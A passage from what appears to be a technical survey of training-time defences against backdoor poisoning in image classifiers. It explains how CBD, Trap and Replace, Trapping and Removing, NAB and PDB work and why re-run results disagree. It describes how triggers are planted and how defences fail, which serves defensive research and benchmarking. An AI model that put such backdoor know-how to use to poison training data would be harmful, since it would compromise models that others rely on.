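Splitting procedures try to stop the final model from learning the labels of suspect images. Other procedures leave those images in the training set and change what the final model learns from them. They discount whatever a network learns too quickly, divert the trigger into a part of the network that can be discarded, or plant a second trigger that overrides the attacker's. Some of these procedures need clean images, and those that plant a second trigger leave the attacker's backdoor in the model.

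### Discounting what a first model learns

Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD) comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*. They treat the attack as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together. The attacker adds the patch and also changes the label, so patch and label are correlated although the patch says nothing about what the picture shows. Let B be 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for any other. Causal inference would remove the confounding by averaging over B:

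P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X, B = 0) × P(B = 0) + P(Y | X, B = 1) × P(B = 1)

Here X is the image, Y is the label, and do(X) means that someone sets the image rather than observing it. Statisticians call this formula the backdoor adjustment, but the name is unrelated to backdoor attacks. The defender cannot use the formula because they don't know B for any image.

CBD is instead designed to separate the trigger's influence on the features from that of the benign content. It trains a first network on all the data for about five epochs, which is long enough to learn many triggers but not most benign features, and then freezes it. It trains a second network for 100 epochs to classify the images using features independent of the first network's. The defender keeps only the second network.

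Let Z be the second network's features and R the first network's. The ideal objective is to minimise

β × I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y) + I(Z; R)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For Z and R it is the average of log [ p(z, r) / (p(z) p(r)) ], which is zero when the two are independent. Suppose R records only whether an image has the patch, and 10% of images do. If Z records the patch as well, the mutual information is 0.33, and if Z ignores the patch and depends only on the object, it is about zero. The other two terms reward features that predict the label and penalise features that retain needless detail about the image.

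Mutual information is hard to calculate for long lists of features, so CBD replaces each term with something simpler. The penalty on detail becomes β‖z‖², the squared length of the feature list. For the independence term, CBD trains a small extra network, the discriminator D, on pairs of feature lists. Some pairs come from the same image, and others come from shuffling the lists within a batch. The discriminator learns to score the true pairs higher, while the second network learns to close the gap:

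L_adv = (average of D on true pairs) − (average of D on shuffled pairs)

If the features are independent, shuffling makes no difference and the gap is zero. Reducing the gap serves the same purpose as reducing mutual information, although the two quantities are different.

The label term becomes cross-entropy with a weight for each image:

w(x) = ℓ₁(x) / (ℓ₁(x) + ℓ₂(x))

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the image's losses under the first and second networks. The complete loss is the weighted cross-entropy plus L_adv plus β‖z‖². The table gives hypothetical weights at the start of the second network's training, when its loss on every image is about 2.3.

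| Image | Loss, first network | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Patched frog labelled "airplane" | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Ordinary frog | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Unusual frog | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| Warped frog labelled "airplane", warp not yet learned | 2.5 | 0.52 |

With these weights, 5,000 patched images have about as much influence as 70 ordinary ones. Some triggers can succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the weights may not be enough without the independence term.

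The last row shows why it matters how long the first network trains. If it stops before learning the trigger, poisoned images get as much weight as unusual benign ones, and its features contain little information about the trigger for the second network to avoid. If it trains too long, it also learns to recognise the objects in the images, such as frogs and airplanes. The weights then no longer single out the poisoned images, and making the second network's features independent of the first's removes information that the second network needs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties.

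The number of epochs (3, 5 or 8) is chosen by cross-validation, with training on four fifths of the data and accuracy measured on the remaining fifth. That fifth is also poisoned, so cross-validation can favour a setting that leaves the classifier with a backdoor.

In the original CIFAR-10 tests, which used a WideResNet-16-1 and a 10% poisoning rate, CBD averaged 87.00% benign accuracy and 1.60% attack success over six attacks, compared with 85.14% and 99.65% for undefended models. Classification errors alone would produce an attack success rate of about 1.4%, so most of the backdoors were gone. The apparent gain in accuracy may come from data augmentation, which the study describes only for the defended models. On unpoisoned data, CBD reached 88.95% accuracy, compared with 89.14% for ordinary training.

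WaNet was the hardest attack to defend against on CIFAR-10, with a success rate of 4.24%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first network learns a warp less easily than a patch. They offer a similar explanation for SIG, which succeeded 5.41% of the time on traffic signs. The independence term is also poorly suited to clean-label attacks. If every striped image is an airplane, even a clean model has features correlated with the stripes, and the term penalises it for recognising airplanes.

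The backdoor also survives more often when more of the images are poisoned. With half of them poisoned, attack success was 1.47% for BadNets but 8.14% for Blend and 8.75% for WaNet.

*Mind Control through Causal Inference* (2025) describes MCCI, which comes closer to the adjustment formula by giving the network an estimate of B. MCCI trains the network on each image together with an indicator of whether the image was attacked. At inference, the defender sets the indicator to "not attacked" for every input, so that the network classifies even a triggered image by its content. The defender has to derive the training indicators from the poisoned data itself, so MCCI still depends on telling poisoned images from benign ones.

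### Trap and Replace

CBD relies on a first network learning the trigger by itself. Two other methods, both abbreviated "TR" or "T&R" in the literature, put the trap inside the network the defender wants to keep.

Trap and Replace, from the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues that also tested ABL on clean data, needs clean images. It divides the network into a stem, which contains most of the layers, and a small classification head at the end. During training it adds another head that redraws the input image from the stem's features. The loss on the poisoned data is

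L = (cross-entropy) + λ₁ × [ ‖x̂ − x‖ + λ₂ × TV(x̂) ]

where x is the image, x̂ is the redrawn version, and TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage noisy pictures. The standard settings are λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.1. The defender then discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on the clean images alone.

Ordinary training can give a patched frog the same features as an airplane, because only the label matters. This is harder when the stem's features must also be sufficient to reconstruct the frog image. That image includes the patch, so the stem probably still represents the trigger. The new head doesn't connect the trigger to "airplane" because it never trains on a patched image.

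Both steps are necessary. On CIFAR-10, a faint-noise attack succeeded 0.72% of the time when the defender used the redrawing task and replaced the head. It succeeded 99.99% of the time when the defender replaced the head without using the task, and 99.96% of the time when the defender used the task but kept the old head.

The size of the head determines how much accuracy the method loses. This table shows the range over four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-16-1, counted here as 14 layers.

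| Layers in the head | Benign accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% to 88.0% | 96.0% to 100.0% |
| 3 (the standard setting) | 80.0% to 84.0% | 0.7% to 12.7% |
| 5 | 73.5% to 77.4% | 0.4% to 13.8% |

A single layer can't hold the whole backdoor, so part of it remains in the stem, but five layers are too many to retrain well on a small clean set.

At the standard setting, Trap and Replace averaged 82.93% accuracy and 4.75% attack success over ten attacks, while undefended models averaged about 89% accuracy and 98% attack success. The method lost about six points of accuracy and did not remove every backdoor, since classification errors alone would produce an attack success rate of only 1.9%. A Trojan watermark trigger still succeeded 12.66% of the time, and Blend 10.59%. Results were better on traffic signs, where accuracy was 95.23%, about one point below the undefended models,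 and attack success was 1.41%.

These tests used 5% of the training set as clean images, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Reducing this to 1,250 lowered accuracy under one attack only from 84.01% to 83.31%, but reducing it to 500 lowered accuracy to 76.99%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.87% accuracy, compared with 89.81% for ordinary training, which is a serious drawback if most data sets are clean.

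### Trapping and Removing

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* introduced Trapping and Removing in August 2026. The method needs no clean images, and it places the trap beside the main network instead of at its end. The trap is a shortcut of two or three convolutional blocks that runs from the input to the final classifier, which both branches share. After training, the defender deletes the shortcut and keeps the main branch.

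The shortcut is large enough to learn a trigger but too small to learn much about a class such as frogs. In a test where both branches contributed equally to the prediction, the shortcut had higher attack success and lower benign accuracy than the main branch during the first few epochs. This difference doesn't last, because the main branch eventually learns the trigger too. The method therefore adds several terms to keep what the two branches learn separate.

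In the full method, the network's prediction combines those of the main branch, P_o, and the shortcut, P_h:

P(x) = w_o × P_o(x) + w_h × P_h(x), with w_o = E(P_o) / (E(P_o) + E(P_h)) and w_h = 1 − w_o

E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, so the less certain branch gets more weight. If the entropy for an image of a frog is 1.0 in the main branch and 0.1 in the shortcut, the main branch gets 91% of the weight and most of the training signal. The main branch can then learn easy benign images that the shortcut has already learned.

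After one epoch with cross-entropy alone, the training loss becomes

L = (cross-entropy of P) + cos(f_o, f_h) − α‖P_o − P_h‖ + [ cos(f_o, c_h) + cos(f_h, c_o) ] − cos(f_h, c_h)

where f_o and f_h are the two branches' features for an image, and c_o and c_h are their average features for all images with the same label in the previous epoch. The second and third terms push apart the two branches' features and predictions. The bracket keeps each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, and the last term keeps the shortcut on its earlier course, which in a poisoned data set leads towards the trigger.

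The shortcut ends up assigning almost every image to the target class with great confidence. For a patched frog, this prediction matches the false label, and the main branch can lower the loss by predicting another class. In one example, the main branch gave the wrong class "ship" a probability of almost 1. Its entropy was then even lower than the shortcut's, so the shortcut had nearly all the weight and matched the false label on its own.

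This example also shows a weakness that the attack success rate does not measure. The main branch has learned to avoid "airplane" when it detects the patch, but not necessarily to predict "frog". With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attack success under BadNets was 0.00%, whereas ordinary errors alone would produce about 0.7%, so the model probably still reacts to the trigger. Robust accuracy would show how often this reaction leads to a wrong prediction, but the study does not report it.

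Over ten attacks with the ResNet-18, the method averaged 93.44% benign accuracy and 0.44% attack success, compared with 94.50% and 94.54% without a defence. WaNet had the highest success rate, 1.86%. DUBA, which hides its trigger in both the pixels and the frequencies of an image, caused the largest loss of accuracy, 3.5 points. Narcissus succeeded 0.27% of the time. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy with a WideResNet-16-1 fell from 91.19% to 90.37%.

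Accuracy fell more in the target class than on average. With the WideResNet, accuracy on airplanes was 84.4%, compared with 90.8% for a model trained on clean data, while no other class lost more than 2.8 points. This is probably because the shortcut also assigns genuine airplanes to "airplane", and the training loss pushes the main branch away from that answer.

The defence can fail completely if the shortcut is the wrong size. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet. "Attention" is a layer that lets the shortcut give more weight to certain regions of the image.

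| Shortcut | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.00% | 0.00% | 81.71% | 86.34% | 1.01% |
| Two blocks (the standard setting) | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.33% | 1.06% | 0.74% |
| Two blocks without attention | 0.00% | 0.00% | 81.41% | 88.08% | 2.73% |
| Three blocks | 0.00% | 0.01% | 80.41% | 65.16% | 1.07% |

A small shortcut cannot reliably learn a complex trigger, while a large one learns it quickly, but its predictions become so confident that the main branch keeps most of the weight and learns the trigger too. These versions of WaNet and Dynamic also include cover samples, which make the backdoor harder to learn.

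The standard design has one block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution, so the defender doesn't have to choose the size. But benign accuracy under WaNet was between 88.0% and 88.9% for all four shortcuts, so if this rule failed on a new network or trigger, the defender could not tell from benign accuracy. The defender has the same problem with the weight α. A value of 1 was enough on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs the defence kept failing until α reached 2. The researchers then lowered it to 1 over the first 50 epochs to recover accuracy.

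### Overriding the trigger with a stamp

A defender can also leave the attacker's backdoor in place and plant a second one that suppresses it. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023) calls its version a non-adversarial backdoor (NAB). The defender's trigger, called a stamp, is a two-by-two-pixel black patch in the upper left corner of the image.

NAB first uses an existing method, such as ABL's isolation step, to pick out 5% of the images as suspects. It then predicts a new label for each suspect and compares it with the given label. If they differ, NAB stamps the image and gives it the new label:

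stamped set = { (S(x), r(x)) : x is a suspect with given label y, and r(x) ≠ y }

S(x) is the stamped image and r(x) is the predicted label. The defender trains on the resulting data in the ordinary way, then stamps every input when the model is in use.

For example, the model learns "airplane" from patched frogs without a stamp and "frog" from patched frogs with one. An ordinary frog has no patch for the stamp to counteract, so stamping it should change little. The defender needs only enough poisoned images to teach the second backdoor.

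On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, NAB averaged 92.44% benign accuracy and 0.52% attack success over five attacks, compared with 94.02% and 99.45% for undefended models. Accuracy fell by less than a point under BadNets, Blend and Dynamic, but by 2.7 points under WaNet and 3.0 under the label-consistent attack, where many of the suspected samples were clean. On Tiny-ImageNet, NAB averaged 62.81% benign accuracy and 0.87% attack success over three attacks, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

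The main version predicts the new labels with a classifier trained on 5% of the data, verified as clean. Another version needs no clean images. It learns features without labels and assigns each suspect image to the class whose average features are closest. Against four attacks, this version averaged 93.63% accuracy and a 0.67% attack success rate.

NAB depends on the suspects including enough poisoned images. Liu and colleagues varied both the poisoning rate and the share of images treated as suspects, using a detector that looks for outliers among the features. The table shows attack success for BadNets.

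| Suspects | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

NAB's stamp is too weak to override the attacker's trigger if there are too few suspects, but with too many, NAB stamps and relabels benign images, which lowers accuracy. At a poisoning rate of 1%, raising the share of suspects from 5% to 10% reduced benign accuracy from 94.5% to 91.2%. The standard 5% works across this range as long as the detector works too.

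Clean-label attacks pose a different problem because NAB then relies on the label predictor making mistakes on the poisoned images. If the new labels were always right, a patched airplane would keep the label "airplane" and NAB would not stamp it. NAB did much worse when Wei and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, averaging 86.61% accuracy and 11.71% attack success. One attack, BPP, which reduces the number of colours in an image, succeeded 76.94% of the time.

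NAB's average robust accuracy was 72.95%, compared with 86.86% in the same test for a version of ABL with extra fine-tuning. More than a quarter of triggered images under NAB therefore ended up in some other wrong class. Liu and colleagues attribute NAB's low figure to inaccurate new labels.

One remedy uses the surviving backdoor. The defender classifies each input with and without the stamp and rejects it if the answers differ. This rejected 94.37% of triggered images and 3.39% of ordinary ones. 99.39% of triggered images were either rejected or classified correctly, and 91.71% of ordinary images were accepted and classified correctly.

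### Overriding the trigger with a reversible label

The proactive defensive backdoor (PDB), from Wei and colleagues, does not look for poisoned images at all. It needs a clean set instead, which in the main tests was 10% the size of the training set, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. The defender adds a defensive trigger to each clean image and moves its label to the next class, as in an all-to-all attack:

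h(y) = (y + 1) mod K

A frog (class 6) becomes a "horse" (class 7), and a truck (class 9) becomes an "airplane" (class 0). The network trains on the untrusted data and these altered copies together, minimising

Σ over untrusted images of ℓ(x, y) + Σ over clean images of [ λ₁ × ℓ(x ⊕ Δ, h(y)) + λ₂ × ℓ(τ(x ⊕ Δ), h(y)) ]

where ℓ is cross-entropy, x ⊕ Δ is the image with the defensive trigger, and τ adds slight random noise. When the model is in use, the defender adds the trigger to every input and reverses the shift:

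answer = h⁻¹( f(x ⊕ Δ) ), where h⁻¹(y) = (y − 1) mod K

For an ordinary frog, the network returns "horse", which the defender converts back to "frog". To return "horse", the network has to recognise the object as well as the defensive trigger. The defender hopes it will do the same for a patched frog.

The training data might not contain any image with both triggers, so PDB has to make the defensive trigger the stronger one. It uses a patch with a pixel value of 2, outside the normal range of 0 to 1, and trains on each altered image five times per epoch. An attacker cannot put that value into a normal image file. The defender must make sure that the software running the model does not clip pixel values to a maximum of 1.

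PDB averaged 91.36% benign accuracy and 0.71% attack success over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with a PreAct-ResNet18 and a 5% poisoning rate. Undefended models averaged 92.89% benign accuracy and 95.03% attack success. For three attacks at poisoning rates from 1% to 40%, PDB's average attack success stayed below 1%.

On Tiny-ImageNet with a vision transformer, PDB appeared to raise average accuracy from 71.07% to 73.03%, but WaNet and BPP had lowered the undefended models' accuracy to between 60% and 64%. Under the other four attacks, PDB reduced accuracy by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

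The attack success rate is a weak test of PDB. Suppose an image of a frog contains both triggers, and the attacker's patch still controls the network, which returns "airplane". The defender subtracts one class and gets "truck", which is wrong but is not the target class, so a score based on the final answers does not count it as a successful attack. Robust accuracy would reveal the failure. Wei and colleagues do provide some evidence that the defensive trigger suppresses the attacker's trigger. Under BadNets, adding the defensive trigger greatly reduced the changes that the attacker's patch caused inside the network.

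### What each procedure demands

This table gives the averages from the original tests on CIFAR-10. The networks and attacks differ, so the scores do not rank the procedures.

| Procedure | Clean images | Main addition to training | Needed at use | Benign accuracy, undefended / defended | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | None | A briefly trained first network and a discriminator | Nothing | 85.1% / 87.0% | 1.6% |
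| Trap and Replace | 2,500 | An image-redrawing head, then a new classification head | Nothing | about 89% / 82.9% | 4.8% |
| Trapping and Removing | None | A shortcut beside the main network | Nothing | 94.5% / 93.4% | 0.4% |
| NAB | 2,500, or none with label-free features | Detection, new labels and a stamp for some suspects | A stamp on every input | 94.0% / 92.4% | 0.5% |
| PDB | 5,000 | Relabelled copies of the clean images with a second trigger | A trigger on every input and a reversed label | 92.9% / 91.4% | 0.7% |

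Re-runs of some of these procedures give very different figures, which the next section compares.

Training time also varies. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports 1,052 seconds for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 1,332 for Trapping and Removing, 2,159 for CBD and 3,360 for PDB. Zhang and colleagues had found that CBD increased training time by only 11% to 14% on the same data set.

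NAB and PDB do not produce a strictly clean model, because the network still responds to the attacker's trigger when the defender's trigger is missing from the input. This may be acceptable for a company that runs the classifier on its own servers and controls every input, but it is a poor choice for someone who plans to publish the model or build it into other people's software.

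## Why the same procedure scores differently in different studies

Most of the scores given so far come from the researchers who invented each procedure. Other researchers who run the same procedure against the same attack sometimes get the opposite result. The table shows three such disagreements on CIFAR-10.

| Procedure and attack | Who ran it | Network | Benign accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
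| DBD, BadNets | Huang and colleagues (original) | ResNet-18 | 92.41% | 0.96% |
| | Chen, Wu and Wang | ResNet-18 | 92.75% | 100% |
| | Zhao and Wressnegger | ResNet-18 | 93.24% | 14.65% |
| ABL, SIG | Li and colleagues (original) | WideResNet-16-1 | 88.27% | 0.09% |
| | Chen, Wu and Wang | ResNet-18 | 79.94% | 98.84% |
| D-ST, BadNets | Chen, Wu and Wang (original) | ResNet-18 | 92.77% | 0.03% |
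| | Zhao and Wressnegger | ResNet-18 | 92.27% | 0.01% |
| | Zhao and Wressnegger | WideResNet-16-1 | 89.04% | 99.97% |

DBD's benign accuracy stayed within one percentage point whether the trigger patch almost never worked or always did, so a defender could not have spotted the defense's failures from its accuracy.

Some results are consistent across studies. For example, ABL kept the success rate of BadNets below 5% in all three studies that tested it, on both networks. But everyone who re-ran a rival's procedure in this table was also proposing a new one. Researchers know their own method best and have a reason to find settings that suit it, so the original scores probably make a method look somewhat better than it is, while re-runs by rivals make it look somewhat worse.

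### A re-run of five procedures

Zhao and Wressnegger made the broadest comparison of procedures that need no clean images, testing their own method, HARVEY, against ABL, DBD, D-ST and CBD. They used six attacks: BadNets, Trojan, Blend, the label-consistent attack, IAB and WaNet. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for the label-consistent attack, which altered half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. Each table cell gives benign accuracy and attack success. The worst accuracy and attack success may come from different attacks.

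| Procedure | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: average | Worst | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1: average | Worst | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.8% / 100% | 93.4% / 100% | 89.8% / 99.5% | 88.3% / 100% | 57.0% / 99.9% | 56.7% / 100% |
| ABL | 88.6% / 11.9% | 79.4% / 55.8% | 82.8% / 5.5% | 78.3% / 10.3% | 47.2% / 16.9% | 44.3% / 100% |
| DBD | 91.8% / 68.8% | 87.9% / 100% | 69.3% / 39.3% | 63.8% / 100% | 51.3% / 100% | 50.7% / 100% |
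| D-ST | 92.5% / 29.6% | 89.9% / 99.7% | 87.3% / 82.9% | 85.0% / 100% | 56.1% / 20.7% | 54.1% / 97.6% |
| CBD | 89.9% / 18.5% | 86.3% / 69.1% | 85.9% / 15.0% | 80.2% / 85.1% | 50.9% / 3.3% | 49.2% / 17.5% |
| HARVEY | 93.5% / 0.8% | 93.1% / 1.2% | 88.9% / 1.2% | 87.2% / 1.8% | 57.1% / 0.1% | 56.3% / 0.5% |

The ResNet-18 averages here are recalculated from the six individual results. The published averages differ from these by up to four points (DBD's published average attack success rate is 73.04%, for example). They are more consistent with an average over seven attacks than over six, so the published table is probably missing a row. The difference does not change the ranking of the procedures.

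Each of the four older procedures failed against at least one attack, and the best of the four varied by dataset. ABL had their lowest average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and CBD had the lowest on Tiny-ImageNet. On German traffic signs with a ResNet-18, D-ST was the best of the four at 18.4%, while ABL, DBD and CBD averaged between 31% and 35%. HARVEY averaged 0.00% there. CBD also lost an average of 18 points of accuracy on the traffic signs, and its largest drop was 43 points, under the Trojan attack.

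Zhao and Wressnegger ran DBD and D-ST at their default settings. For CBD, they tried three lengths of training for the first network and kept the one with the highest benign accuracy. For ABL, they tried six values of the loss threshold, from 0 to 0.5, and kept the best defensive result. No defender could choose a threshold that way, so ABL's figures are better than a user should expect. WaNet still had a success rate of 55.81% against ABL on a ResNet-18, even with the best of the six thresholds.

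HARVEY had a different advantage because its designers studied its settings on the same kinds of attack they used to compare it with other defenses. Some of those settings work only within a narrow range. ASD and PIPD both did far worse when other researchers tested them than in their original tests, so HARVEY's scores need an independent check too.

Running times differed even more than accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 0.52 hours, ABL 0.56, CBD 0.60, HARVEY 0.95, D-ST 1.76 and DBD 19.25. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training took 3.19 hours, HARVEY 5.68 and DBD 114.13. Zhao and Wressnegger write that HARVEY is slightly faster than ABL and CBD, but in their measurements a single run of HARVEY took longer than a single run of either. HARVEY would be faster if the times for ABL and CBD included the search for good settings.

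Much of DBD's running time in the re-run comes from training the feature extractor without labels for 1,000 epochs. Huang and colleagues used 100 to save time. They estimate that label-free training takes about four times as long as ordinary training, and the final semi-supervised stage about twice as long. If those ratios apply to each epoch, the original version would have taken about three and a half hours instead of 19.

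### Network size

The choice of network has the most direct evidence of the possible causes of disagreement, because Zhao and Wressnegger ran the same attacks and procedures on two networks. When they switched from ResNet-18 to the much smaller WideResNet-16-1, the success rate of BadNets against D-ST rose from 0.01% to 99.97%.

D-ST went wrong at the split. It caught 99.98% of the patched images with the ResNet-18 but only 7.28% with the smaller network. Of the images it flagged with the smaller network, 10.48% were poisoned, about the same share as in the whole data set, so sensitivity to rotation picked out poisoned images no better than a random draw. Zhao and Wressnegger explain that the small network cannot learn the benign task completely before the split. If its features for ordinary frogs are unstable, rotation will change them as much as it changes the features of patched images.

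However, the re-run may not have followed the original D-ST design exactly. D-ST treats a fixed 20% of the images as clean, and Zhao and Wressnegger counted all the rest as suspect when they measured the split. On CIFAR-10 that would make 40,000 suspect images, of which at most 5,000 (12.5%) could be poisoned. Yet they report that 89.02% of the suspect images were poisoned under the Trojan attack, which implies only about 5,600 suspect images. Either they used different group sizes or they measured something other than what they describe. If the re-run did depart from the original design, that may partly explain the failure on the small network.

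A defence can work better on a smaller network. ABL held WaNet's attack success rate to 4.14% on the small network but only to 55.81% on the larger one. CBD held IAB to 1.04% on the small network and 69.10% on the larger one, but it did worse against Blend on the small network (85.12%) than on the larger one (5.77%). DBD also had a lower average attack success rate on the small network, but its accuracy was 20 points lower there, probably because a small network learns poorer features without labels. A defence's score on one network is therefore weak evidence of how it will score on a larger or smaller one.

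Differences in network architecture may explain some of the disagreement about ABL and SIG, since Li and colleagues used a WideResNet-16-1 and Chen, Wu and Wang used a ResNet-18. They cannot explain the disagreement about DBD and BadNets, because all three results in the first table are for a ResNet-18.

### The poisoning rate and the target class

The studies also used different poisoning rates, but this alone does not explain why DBD failed in some of them. Huang and colleagues used 5% for BadNets; Chen, Wu and Wang used effectively 9%; and Zhao and Wressnegger used 10%. A higher rate gives the network more chances to learn the trigger, but Huang and colleagues also tried rates up to 20% on CIFAR-10, and DBD still prevented the backdoor.

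What went wrong inside DBD is clearer than why. In the re-run with a ResNet-18, attack success followed the amount of poison left in the half of the data that kept its labels:

| Attack | Leftover poisoning rate in DBD's labelled half | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 2.83% | 15.27% |
| BadNets | 2.91% | 14.65% |
| Trojan | 8.88% | 99.99% |
| IAB | 11.58% | 83.23% |
| Blend | 11.61% | 99.91% |

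In the original BadNets test, only eight poisoned images kept their labels, a leftover rate of 0.03%. Chen, Wu and Wang also suspect that the split was at fault, and suggest that symmetric cross-entropy failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

The splits may differ because of the target class. The two re-runs used "airplane", while Huang and colleagues used "cat", a class so hard to learn that DBD may have removed most of its labels, correct or not. This is a guess, and testing it would require running DBD with both target classes and everything else unchanged. Zhao and Wressnegger ran such a test across all ten target classes, but only for HARVEY.

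Another possible cause is that roughly 500 of the poisoned images in Zhao and Wressnegger's re-run really were airplanes. These could account for much of the 14.65%, but not for the 100% that Chen, Wu and Wang measured, because all of their poisoned images came from other classes.

For ABL and SIG, the poisoning rate is a more plausible cause. Li and colleagues give a rate of 10%, and if that is a share of the whole training set, every image in the target class had stripes. Chen, Wu and Wang altered only a tenth of the target class, or 500 images. ABL isolates 500 images, so to fill that set with poisoned images it would need to find a tenth of the striped images in the first study but all of them in the second. SIG is also one of the triggers that networks learn slowly. However, Chen, Wu and Wang also poisoned 500 images in the label-consistent attack, and ABL reduced that attack's success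 rate to 0.31%, so a low poisoning rate is not enough to make ABL fail.

### Attacks that share a name

Two studies can both report results against "WaNet" or "BadNets" but use different triggers. Zhao and Wressnegger used a coloured two-by-two-pixel square for BadNets on CIFAR-10 but a small picture of an apple on Tiny-ImageNet. Their Blend overlay was a cartoon on CIFAR-10 and random noise on Tiny-ImageNet. When a defence does worse on Tiny-ImageNet, the cause may be the new trigger, the extra classes or both.

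The problem is worse for attacks whose original versions controlled the training process. Huang and colleagues converted WaNet into a data-only attack, as the re-run later did. On their ImageNet subset, a grid size of 4, which works on CIFAR-10, gave an attack success rate of only 6.87%, even at double the usual warping strength. They had to raise the grid size to 224 to reach 96.22%. They also had to leave out the attack's "noise mode", which adds randomly warped images with their correct labels, because including it cut attack success to 31.72%.

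Abad and colleagues found that WaNet, without a defence, had an average success rate of only about 43% on CIFAR-100 and 54% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 99.92% in the re-run on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. A defended score of 20% would therefore be a drop of about 23, 34 and 80 percentage points respectively. A researcher who kept the CIFAR-10 settings on ImageNet would have found that almost any defence appeared to stop WaNet, and could have caught the mistake only by checking the undefended score.

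Trigger opacity may also explain some of the differences, since a fainter overlay is harder for a network to learn and for a defence to find, but it does not explain the largest disagreement about Blend. Huang and colleagues laid a cartoon over the CIFAR-10 images at 10% opacity, and the attack succeeded against DBD 1.73% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger used the same cartoon at the same opacity, and the attack succeeded against DBD 99.91% of the time.

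### Training details and hindsight

Data augmentation can change how much a defence appears to reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues used it only for the defended models, and ABL appeared to raise accuracy under BadNets from 85.43% to 86.11%. Zhao and Wressnegger measured a fall from 89.80% to 82.72% with the same small network and poisoning rate. Their undefended network was 4.4 points more accurate than Li and colleagues', which is about what augmentation might add. This better baseline accounts for most of the difference between the 0.7-point gain and the 7.1-point loss.

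ABL's unlearning stage also differed in length, lasting 20 epochs in the original and five in the re-run. DBD's label-free stage was ten times longer in the re-run. Longer training without labels could help a network learn the trigger, but there is some evidence against this. Huang and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs for the feature maps described earlier, and images with the BadNets patch still lay among images of their true class.

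The effect of choosing settings with hindsight is much easier to see for DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise, because Huang and colleagues published their whole search over its settings. The table gives accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10 at three noise scales.

| Noise scale | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.77% / 100% | 68.10% / 72.47% | 66.85% / 72.75% |
| 0.3 | 52.48% / 99.99% | 53.05% / 20.68% | 52.13% / 39.78% |
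| 0.5 | 44.24% / 14.56% | 45.26% / 14.19% | 41.56% / 39.11% |

The reported setting for each attack was the one with the largest difference between accuracy and attack success. This setting was 0.5 for BadNets and 0.3 for the other two attacks. A defender who had chosen 0.3 after testing on Blend would have had no protection against BadNets. One study could therefore report an attack success rate of 15% and another 100% for the same method, attack and network, and both would be correct.

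### Chance

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs of the same procedure never give quite the same model. Abad and colleagues measured this variation by running each defence ten times on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, against BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Benign accuracy was stable for most of the defences, but attack success rate varied widely for more than half. They recommend that researchers repeat every experiment and report the spread.

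DBD's results may be especially sensitive to chance because it ranks the images again after every epoch of its final stage. If enough poisoned images keep their labels for the network to learn the trigger, their loss falls, which makes them even more likely to keep their labels in the next round. If too few do, the network never learns the trigger and the poisoned images' loss stays high. A small difference at the start could therefore determine whether the attack success rate ends up near zero or near 100%. Zhao and Wressnegger report only one figure for each combination of attack and network, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens.

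### What 183 papers report

The disagreements above concern a handful of procedures, but in *SoK*, the survey introduced earlier, Abad and colleagues examined more broadly how researchers test backdoor defences. They read 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. About a third of the defences in these papers act during training, and nearly 60% act on a finished model.

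Among papers at AI conferences, about 65% report attack success and 48% report benign accuracy. At security conferences, the shares are 80% and 39%. Some omissions are understandable, because a method that only detects backdoors has no repaired model to score. But a procedure that trains a model is hard to judge from either score alone. Only about 5% of the papers report running time, and most do not discuss what the defence does to unpoisoned data.

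The tests are also similar to one another. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, and most of the networks were versions of ResNet. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack. There is even less evidence for data other than images. Of 160 defences that Abad and colleagues sorted by data type, 140 worked with only one type, most often images.

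### The same defences on larger data sets

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves, including the secure training procedures ABL, CBD, PDB and Trap and Replace. Their 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time and covered MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four networks, five attacks, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, as well as unpoisoned data. They did not develop any of the four secure training procedures, so they had less reason than most to favour one of them.

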